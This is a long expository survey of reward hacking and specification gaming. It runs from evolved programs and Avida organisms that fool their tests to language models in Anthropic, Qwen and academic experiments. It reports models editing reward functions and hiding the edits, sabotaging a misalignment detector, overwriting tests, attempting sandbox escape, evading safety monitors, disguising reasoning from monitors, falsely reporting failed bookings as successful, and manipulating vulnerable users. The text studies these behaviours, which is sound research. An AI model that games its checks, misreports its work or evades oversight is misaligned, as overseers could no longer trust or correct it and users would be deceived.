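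A system can also leave the instrument alone and make its errors where the instrument can't detect them. In one entry in the catalogue, the owner of a real Roomba vacuum cleaner connected it to a neural network, which was rewarded for speed and penalised whenever the bumper sensors registered a collision. The network learned to drive the Roomba backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

The digital organisms that "played dead" are a more elaborate case. They lived in Avida, a research platform where short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. An organism that performs certain tasks runs faster and so replicates faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutation, so he had to stop their replication rate from improving. He set the system to pause after every mutation, measure the mutant in a separate test environment, and delete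 it if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. This let them pass the test and then replicate quickly among the rest of the population.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, though less than before, because the organisms began performing the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow enough to pass its test. Only new mutants were tested, so if one passed, its exact copies could multiply without being tested again. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster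 than its ancestors while the experiment was running.

The catalogue traces this case to experiments that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001, and Lehman and colleagues give the fuller account. The test correctly recorded how fast each mutant replicated while under test, so the organisms did not tamper with it. They did evolve to respond to a cue that distinguished the test from ordinary life, which GenProg's programs never did. But they were reacting to particular numbers, without any concept of a test. The later strategy did not need the cue, because selection against replicators that tested as fast was enough to favour organisms whose speed the test missed.

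### Removing the source of losses

In another famous case, a program paused Tetris to avoid losing, which is closer to blocking a bad result than to disabling the measurement of it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) gives the first report of this behaviour. The paper appeared at a humorous computer-science conference on 1 April, with a note that the work was real.

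Murphy's program plays Nintendo games without knowing their rules. Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly, and the program searched the console's memory for values that generally went up. It used increases in these values as its score. To choose its next button presses, it simulated many possible continuations and compared how the values changed in each.

Murphy's program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. It could pause because Murphy's recording included the start button, which he had needed to get through the menus. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that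 the program counted a paused game as modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept rising.

Murphy's program had a kind of foresight that GenProg lacked, because its simulations could show that the game was about to end. It still only compared numbers in memory and had no representation of being measured. It also did not learn a policy from reward. The case shows what a search can do with a poorly chosen score, and is only indirect evidence about what training would produce.

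The tic-tac-toe player came from a class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. The student had encoded the output to cover a very wide range of coordinates, so the network could make moves extremely far away.

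Evolution favoured networks that immediately played on a distant square, because this won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their picture of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Lehman and colleagues' collection is the earliest source the catalogue gives for this case. The network's score depended on winning, and it won by disabling its opponents, without altering how the tournament recorded wins. Its only input was the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory or the tournament.

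A less famous result in the same collection is more relevant to the removal of error. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting this to help them adapt. Instead, the populations evolved to stop mutating altogether, which removed the main source of their errors. Most mutations are harmful, so an organism does better in the short run without them, but a population without mutations can no longer improve.

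The effect disappeared when researchers stopped selecting mainly for short-term gains. In the break-even formula for tampering, a short horizon discourages interference because the losses come before the gains. In this case the gains came first, and the short horizon caused the effect.

### Shortcuts in systems that cannot act

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could perform perfectly by treating each item as the opposite of the last. They fixed this by randomising the order.

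Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of modern networks come from shortcuts, which are rules that do well on the usual tests but fail under different conditions. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but fails when the shapes move, because it has learned their positions rather than their shapes. The usual test, on pictures held back from training, would not reveal this because those pictures have the same layout.

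In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on scans from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the National Institutes of Health scans. A network could therefore do well by identifying where a scan came from, and separate networks could do this almost perfectly.

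Zech and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a scan without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and sorting the scans by hospital alone achieved 0.86. The trained network achieved 0.93 on new scans from the two hospital systems but only 0.82 on scans from a third, in Indiana. Some of the drop may reflect other differences between the hospitals, but the network had clearly lost a clue it had been using.

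Rogero counts this as reward hacking, and points out that it happened without reinforcement learning. Training found a rule that scored well for the wrong reason, but a classifier's labels don't change the next image it receives or the recorded diagnosis. The pneumonia network could not have sent sick patients to one hospital to make them easier to identify, or edited the records used to grade its answers. Shortcut learning is good evidence that training finds the easy features in a fixed set of data, but it tells us nothing about what a system does when it can change that data.

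### The drone that never flew

The most widely repeated story about an AI removing a source of lost points is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

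News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it, though he considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

As a thought experiment, the story belongs with the formal results. If the score counts only destroyed sites, and the operator can withhold permission and is within the drone's reach, attacking the operator can be the best policy. But no learner found that policy, and we cannot infer from the story whether one would have.

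### How much these cases can prove

The genuine cases prove that a search driven by a score can interfere with its measurement. The deleted file alone shows that the search needs neither intelligence nor a concept of its grader to do this. The cases also show that interference takes little skill when the measurement is easy to reach.

The recorded cases don't show how often systems take shortcuts or disable measurements. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits", and leave the question of how common such surprises are to future work. Researchers whose programs did the task as intended had nothing to submit. Lehman and colleagues also argue that many surprises go unpublished, because researchers fix the fault and report only the final experiment. Striking cases are over-represented in the collections and dull ones may never be recorded,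 so we can't say whether a reader of the literature would overestimate or underestimate the rate.

GenProg's results come closer to giving a rate for shortcuts. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* and found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs. Most of the reported repairs did not give the right output even on the tests' own inputs, and had passed because the evaluation scripts were faulty. The great majority amounted to deleting part of the program. A blind search thus usually passed the weak evaluation without fixing the bug, but these figures don't measure how often GenProg tampered with the evaluation itself.

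Nearly all the shortcuts were also found by accident during search, which fits Rogero's account of simple learners. One possible exception is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own rules. According to the catalogue, it gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items. Eurisko tampered with the record of who deserved credit, but this doesn't show that it understood what the record was for. Similarly, a simulated robot hand fooled a human viewer by hovering in front of an object, which did not require it to understand the viewer.

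Because these systems had no concept of a grader, they are poor evidence about systems that have one. Relying on them might lead us to underestimate the risk, since a system that understands its tests can look for the file that GenProg hit by chance. It might also lead us to overestimate the risk, since random mutation tries destructive actions that a trained policy would rarely take. In all the detailed cases, the benefit came within the same test, game or round of selection, so none required a system to give up reward for days while it worked its way towards the camera.

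## Training experiments with automated graders

In a training experiment, researchers can measure how often interference happens and control what the learner can access. Anecdotes such as GenProg's deleted file don't give a rate, because nobody counted the programs that didn't interfere. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models. The results depend heavily on whether anyone told the model about the hack, whether it could access the grader, how long it trained where hacking was rewarded, and how hard the task was to do honestly.

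### Two scores on one map

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. On several maps, the agent is trained on an observed reward, while a hidden score, which it never sees, measures how well it does what the designers wanted. A high observed reward with a low hidden score is a sign of reward hacking. On one map, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket to make every tomato look watered.

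Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents sometimes switched abruptly to reward hacking, so a reward that works for one agent may fail for a slightly more capable one. Uesato and colleagues (2020) used a method called decoupled approval to remove an incentive to tamper with feedback. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on another that it picked independently. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, training doesn't credit that action with the inflated score.

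In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the gridworlds as text so that language models could play them. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two maps where the observed and hidden scores can differ. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and didn't show the later gap between the two scores, so the training on observed reward produced the gap.

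On the Boat Race map, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction around a track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, since the models can read the map well enough to find the nearest reward at once and so never try a lap.

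Their other results suggest a further reason, which is that training would have done little to reinforce laps even if the smaller models had tried them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested without training it on the maps, did complete laps. Its hidden score was 48, but its observed reward was only 24, barely more than the smaller models got from one arrow.

On the other map, called Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a penalised square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, near the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. These scores fit an agent that avoids the square when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise. In two of its three runs, the next largest model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden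 score of about 10. Training also improved the hidden score, especially in the largest model, but the observed reward ended about 15 points higher at both sizes.

Çağatan and Zhao tried to close the gap by giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and letting them see more of their own recent moves. None of this worked, although the prompt to explore delayed the shortcut.

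A third map shows that training can reward giving up even when the two scores agree. The agent has to cross an island and loses a point for each step. Falling into the water ends the episode, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering without finding the goal. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They had apparently mistaken it for the goal, and the reward reinforced the mistake.

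None of these maps lets the agent alter its measurement. The tomato map does, but Çağatan and Zhao tested models on it without training them there. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13 and a hidden score of 3, which is consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the prompt didn't mention the goal or the reward, so the model may not have known it was supposed to water anything. When the researchers told another model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

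### Models that set their own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on answering questions. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward, which gave it direct control over the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external check determined the reward. In a third, the model gave no grade, and the external check again determined the reward.

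In the first condition, the best policy is for the model to give itself the top grade, which takes no effort and works immediately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that this policy beats honest grading at any discount factor, unless honest work is certain to earn full marks. In the experiment, training found the policy within 500 rounds. When the task was to summarise news articles in one sentence, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external grader, both were about 0.20.

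When a model graded its own summaries but the grades did not affect its reward, they exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. More than half of the inflation therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37.

Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, when the models had to decide whether a film review was positive. The paper suggests that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed top grade more attractive. A simpler explanation may be that grades are capped at 1, so a model that is usually right has little room to inflate them. Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its score without abandoning the task.

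Training made high numbers more likely because they earned more reward than low ones, so neither model needed to understand what a grader was. The experiment confirms that reward alone is enough to produce tampering when tampering takes a single step that the model will try anyway. It doesn't show whether a model would look for a grader it hadn't been given access to.

### From flattery to the reward code

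In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied that harder question by training a language model on a series of tasks, each of which offered a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task gave the model access to a copy of its own code, including the function that calculated its reward.

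The researchers tested the model on this final task without training it there, to see whether its earlier habits would carry over. It edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful, without any of the cheating tasks, never tampered with its reward function in 100,000 trials.

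That difference is too large to be luck, so the earlier tasks must have caused it. If the trials were independent, a model that never tampers in 100,000 attempts very probably has a true rate below 3 in 100,000, whereas the trained model's rate was about 137 in 100,000.

Turner argues that training cannot reinforce tampering that never occurs, but here tampering did occur, at a low rate of one in 730 attempts. A developer who samples many thousands of attempts would expect to see it repeatedly. If training then used the edited reward, each occurrence would make the next more likely. Denison and colleagues measured only how often the behaviour first appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly training would make it more common.

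Standard training to make the model harmless didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Flattering users was the mildest and most visible form of cheating, and retraining the model not to do it substantially reduced tampering, even though tampering was much more serious and the retraining hadn't targeted it. The model still tampered more often than the comparison model.

The researchers also made it easier for the model to think of tampering by telling it that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad in which to plan. Anthropic did not claim that the models then in public use would tamper in realistic conditions.

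### Cheating in real coding tasks

The tasks in that experiment were artificial. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used programming environments from the company's real training. According to The Decoder's article *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward and then trained it in those environments, where it learned to cheat.

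It also learned behaviours that its training did not reward. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this to avoid a shutdown, then gave a reassuring answer. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misaligned models.

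This sabotage resembles tampering with a measurement process, but that process did not determine the model's reward. A program trained only to pass tests gets no extra reward for weakening a detector in a different study. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment, a term from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Evans's group trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave dangerous advice and praised Hitler.

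Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned on programming tasks. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the misalignment.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. It greatly reduced the misalignment, whereas strict warnings against cheating made it worse. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats after a warning is rewarded for disobedience as well as for cheating, while one that cheats with permission is rewarded for following instructions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses the technique in training Claude as a backstop against hacks the company fails to detect.

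Permission to cheat does not stop the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also rewrite the file that checks its answer. When the training prompt described the loophole, two Qwen models used it nearly 100% of the time. After the researchers removed the description, the cheating almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply ingrained in the model.

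That conclusion may be too optimistic for a deployed system, because a later prompt could resemble the one used in training. Rogero notes that researchers have found gaps in the technique, citing work by Dubiński and colleagues on misalignment that reappears in particular contexts. He adds that nobody has a good understanding of why the technique works.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) finds that the wording of a prompt can also change whether a model acknowledges its hacks. In its experiments, four small models were trained under five framings of the prompt. Under every framing, almost all the submissions that passed were hacks, most of which falsified the signal that a program gives when it finishes. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged the hack in its reasoning in at least 98% of hacks under two framings, and in at most 2% under the other three.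 Gemma-3-12B acknowledged it in more than 88% under every framing. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might therefore report a large drop in cheating when the amount of cheating has hardly changed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model hints about the hacks, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have found them by itself. They also used Anthropic's private environments, which made the result hard for outsiders to check. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it without those environments and released their code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report finding only part of the effect.

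### Eighty faulty environments

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) links to the study as early research into how misalignment arises.

The training used 80 of Anthropic's real environments in which the company had seen reward hacking or judged it possible, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In simulations afterwards, the model tried to escape from its sandbox (the isolated system it ran in), attacked internal systems and those of outside organisations, and altered its own reward function. It also tried to evade safety monitoring and, according to Exame (2026), to obtain login credentials. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved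 this way to a similar degree.

These actions are much more elaborate than editing a test file. Anthropic concluded that a model that often succeeds at reward hacking in training may learn to take long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task. This matters for the horizon argument because a model that attacks another organisation's systems to pass a test must take many steps before it gets any reward.

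But on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus model, according to Astral Codex Ten. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This differs from MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that cheating led to hidden goals and sabotage. The two experiments differ in several ways, including their training environments and use of hints, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

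The effect of the visible grader is evidence that the model's behaviour depended on being graded. It fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 favoured the grader's preferences more as training progressed. However, the grader might have cued a trained habit, much as the test environment's inputs did for Ofria's digital organisms. To distinguish reward-seeking from habit, researchers would need a visible grader that the model believes rewards honesty. A model that seeks reward should then behave well, while a model acting from habit should continue to attack.

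The 80 environments were real, but Anthropic had selected them for their faults. In an earlier review, the company had found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the environments it was using for training. Ordinary training therefore included some of the same material, mixed with much more sound material.

### Taking the hack away

Another kind of experiment keeps the ordinary training but tries to remove the opportunity to cheat. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba did this with its coding model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks built from real software faults that developers had already fixed on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model has to repair the faulty version, and tests check the repair. The model could copy the published fix, so the team removed the links that led to it.

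As training went on, the model began to look for other ways to reach the published history. The team then added a blocker to stop these attempts and compared training with and without it. Rogero reproduces the comparison of benchmark scores over the course of training and takes it as evidence that training strengthens cheating when cheating succeeds.

The Qwen case is better evidence about ordinary training than the experiments with deliberately corrupted models, because nobody had hinted at the hack or set out to produce a cheating model. But copying a published fix counts as sidestepping the tests, because they still run and report correctly. The new attempts after each restriction don't necessarily mean that the model was aiming at its score. A model that tries many commands will sometimes find one that works, and training will then reinforce it.

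The same report also describes cheating by some of the AI agents that the team used to build the training environments. The agents had to write a script that could tell the faulty version of a program from the repaired one, and some took superficial shortcuts that produced checks that didn't work. The team filtered these out and trained a dedicated model to build better environments. If developers missed such faults, the next model would be graded by faulty checks.

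*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models in an environment that allowed hacking. Without a countermeasure, the models hacked 79% and 75% of the time. The most effective countermeasure changed how strongly training reinforced each attempt, and it reduced the rates to 18% and 16%.

| Model | Countermeasure | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 79.0% | 11.5% |
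| Qwen3-4B | Changed reinforcement | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Changed reinforcement | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Both models solved about three quarters more LeetCode programming problems when they hacked less. If a model gets full marks for a trick, training no longer pushes it to learn the skill. If it cannot do the task honestly, the trick remains the better policy, so the model never overcomes the difficulty that made hacking attractive.

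Reward hacking can also transfer to other tasks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a model in a version of the arithmetic environment from *Countdown-Code*, then tested it on two sets of programming problems. The model overwrote the tests in one set, as it had done in training, and in the other it wrote the expected answers directly into its code, a hack it had not encountered before. The researchers had modified both sets to be checked in much the same way as the original puzzles, so the transfer was between fairly similar tasks.

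Penalising suspicious behaviour is also risky. Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Rogero reports that if they also make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and go on cheating. The monitor is then part of the measurement process, so deceiving it is another way to improve the score.

### Programs that edit their own evaluation

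Some recent systems improve without any change to the model's weights. The model rewrites the program that runs it, called a harness, which controls its tools, memory and workflow. An outer loop tests each new version and keeps the ones that score well. If the harness includes the code that runs the tests or records the results, the model can change how it is scored.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined the published records of five self-improving systems. In one example, two edited lines in a large and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. An automated auditor, the language model GPT 5.6 Luna, found tampering of some kind in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

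These rates use a very broad definition of tampering, which includes incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, whether or not the edit helped that version succeed. The auditor also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues planted edits in real changes, it detected 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6% of the matching harmless edits. At that rate, a change with ten independent harmless edits would have a nearly even chance of triggering at least one false alarm. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain why the rates differ so much between systems, but the true rates could be much lower.

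Krueger and colleagues' work on distributional shift suggests why the outer loop matters. A model may edit a scoring program by accident, as GenProg did, and selection may keep the edit if it helps. Wang and colleagues found that tampering often persisted in the lineage of the best-scoring agent. Selection for tampering would produce this pattern, but a harmful edit can also survive because it arrived in the same change as a useful one.

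### What the designs isolate

The experiments differ too much for their rates of cheating to be compared directly. Even if two models end up cheating on every task, their results mean different things if one was given a hint and the other found the same hack unaided.

| Experiment | How the model came to the hack | Grader within reach | Trained where that hack paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text gridworlds | Found it unaided | No | Yes |
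| Self-graded reward | Asked for a grade | Yes | Yes |
| Denison and colleagues | Practised milder cheating | Yes | No |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Received hints | Yes | Yes |
| Hacker Opus | Trained in environments chosen for their faults | In at least some tests | Not on the simulated attacks |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Found it unaided | No, but the answers were | Yes |

These results fit the general account of training on reward. Models quickly learned to tamper with the grader when they could reach it in one step and were rewarded immediately. Tampering was rare in 2024 when models had to generalise from milder cheating, but the Hacker Opus study found more ambitious behaviour after training on many faulty tasks. The clearest cases of models finding a hack unaided, in the gridworlds and the Qwen training, involve sidestepping.

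None of these experiments varies only the difficulty of solving the task honestly. This is a serious omission, because a model that usually succeeds honestly has little to gain from tampering. Results from small models on hard problems may therefore exaggerate a more capable model's incentive to tamper on the same problems. But developers tend to give more capable models harder problems, which increases that incentive again.

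Denison and colleagues' model, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model and Hacker Opus are model organisms. Researchers use this term from biology for models they have deliberately trained to have a flaw so that they can study it. Model organisms can show what causes a flaw. Hacker Opus behaved much worse than the same model did before its special training, so the training is the natural explanation. Researchers can also use model organisms to test remedies such as inoculation prompting before a comparable flaw appears by accident.

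A model organism can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce the flaw, because its creators choose the hints, the proportion of faulty tasks and the number of training steps, often to get a clear effect. Their success shows that training can produce the flaw in this way, but not that it would happen to a developer who was trying to avoid it.

Experiments could also understate the effect, because ordinary training of a leading model may last much longer, use a more capable model and include hacks that nobody has noticed. A researcher who plants a loophole knows where to look for its effects, but a developer may not. Even so, the company's own figure of 10% faulty environments is far below the share in a training set made up entirely of suspect ones. The effect might grow steadily with the proportion of faulty tasks, or appear only above some threshold. To find out,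 researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of sound and faulty tasks.

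## Experiments in which the judge is a person

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the viewers judge depth.

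Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices, assuming that a viewer prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If viewers prefer hovering to an honest but clumsy grasp nine times in ten, the best fit gives hovering a reward that is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The policy then learns to hover.

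Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that viewers answer at random a tenth of the time. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but a two-dimensional image misleads every viewer in the same way, so the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

The hand exploited a mistake that its viewers were already making. A system could also change its judges, so that they come to like whatever it can easily supply, or remove them, so that they can't give it a bad score. There is good evidence that systems learn to exploit existing mistakes, some evidence from simulations that they can learn to change people, and very little evidence that they learn to remove them.

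### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at judging a language model's output after the model has been trained for human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the questions, the reward came from two reward models fitted to earlier human judgements. One was fitted to judgements of this task, and the other to the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. There were too few human judgements of the programs to fit a reward model. The human evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest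 tests in the benchmark.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to assess each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to assess each program. None of them knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
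|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so the rise wasn't due to laziness. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote. It could have learned this without any idea of an evaluator, because it was trained to pass simple tests and the evaluators also wrote simple tests.

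When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later showed that the training code had cut the passages too short. By another language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passages. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, their trained models chose the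 same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then restored the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking, which they define as proxy reward rising while accuracy falls, entirely to the missing text. But in their last run, it had already disappeared with the newer model and prompts, even though the text was still missing. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't tell whether the remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. Nor did they retrain the models that wrote programs. In that experiment, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length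 of the solutions, and the length limit might itself encourage dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as realistic, because human judges often have limited information. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one for hiding it from the policy too. The experiment still shows what can happen when a model cannot do the task and its grader cannot check the answer. Honest work then has a low chance of success, so under the break-even formula for tampering, even a modest gain from persuasion is worthwhile. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a model that could have found the right answer.

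### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users, rather than paid annotators, supply the reward. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but it may have a good deal about a user, from the conversation or from stored memories.

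The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, as if users had given them a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and agreed with extreme political views. In another scenario, users asked it to book tickets, but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

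In these runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of users who did so to as little as 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why it would. Suppose 2% of users like harmful encouragement and the rest like good advice, and each user scores a reply 1 if they like it and 0 if they don't.

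| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2%, good advice for the rest | 1.00 |

Targeting earns the most reward, but it raises the average rating by only 0.02, so a company that tracked average ratings might not notice it. Training can still produce it, because each update depends on individual conversations, and the harmful reply gets a thumbs up when the user likes encouragement.

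The chatbot could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with a description of the user. The researchers described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The targeting also appeared when no user was described as gullible, so the chatbot needed only some cue that correlated with the ratings.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Conventional safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, a form of manipulation the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

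When the researchers let the trained chatbot reason privately, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes planned to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, but these transcripts are little evidence that the chatbot was consciously pursuing thumbs up.

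If a few users reward such advice, a model can learn during training to identify them. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward it, because Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of reply. They did not try this on real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems.

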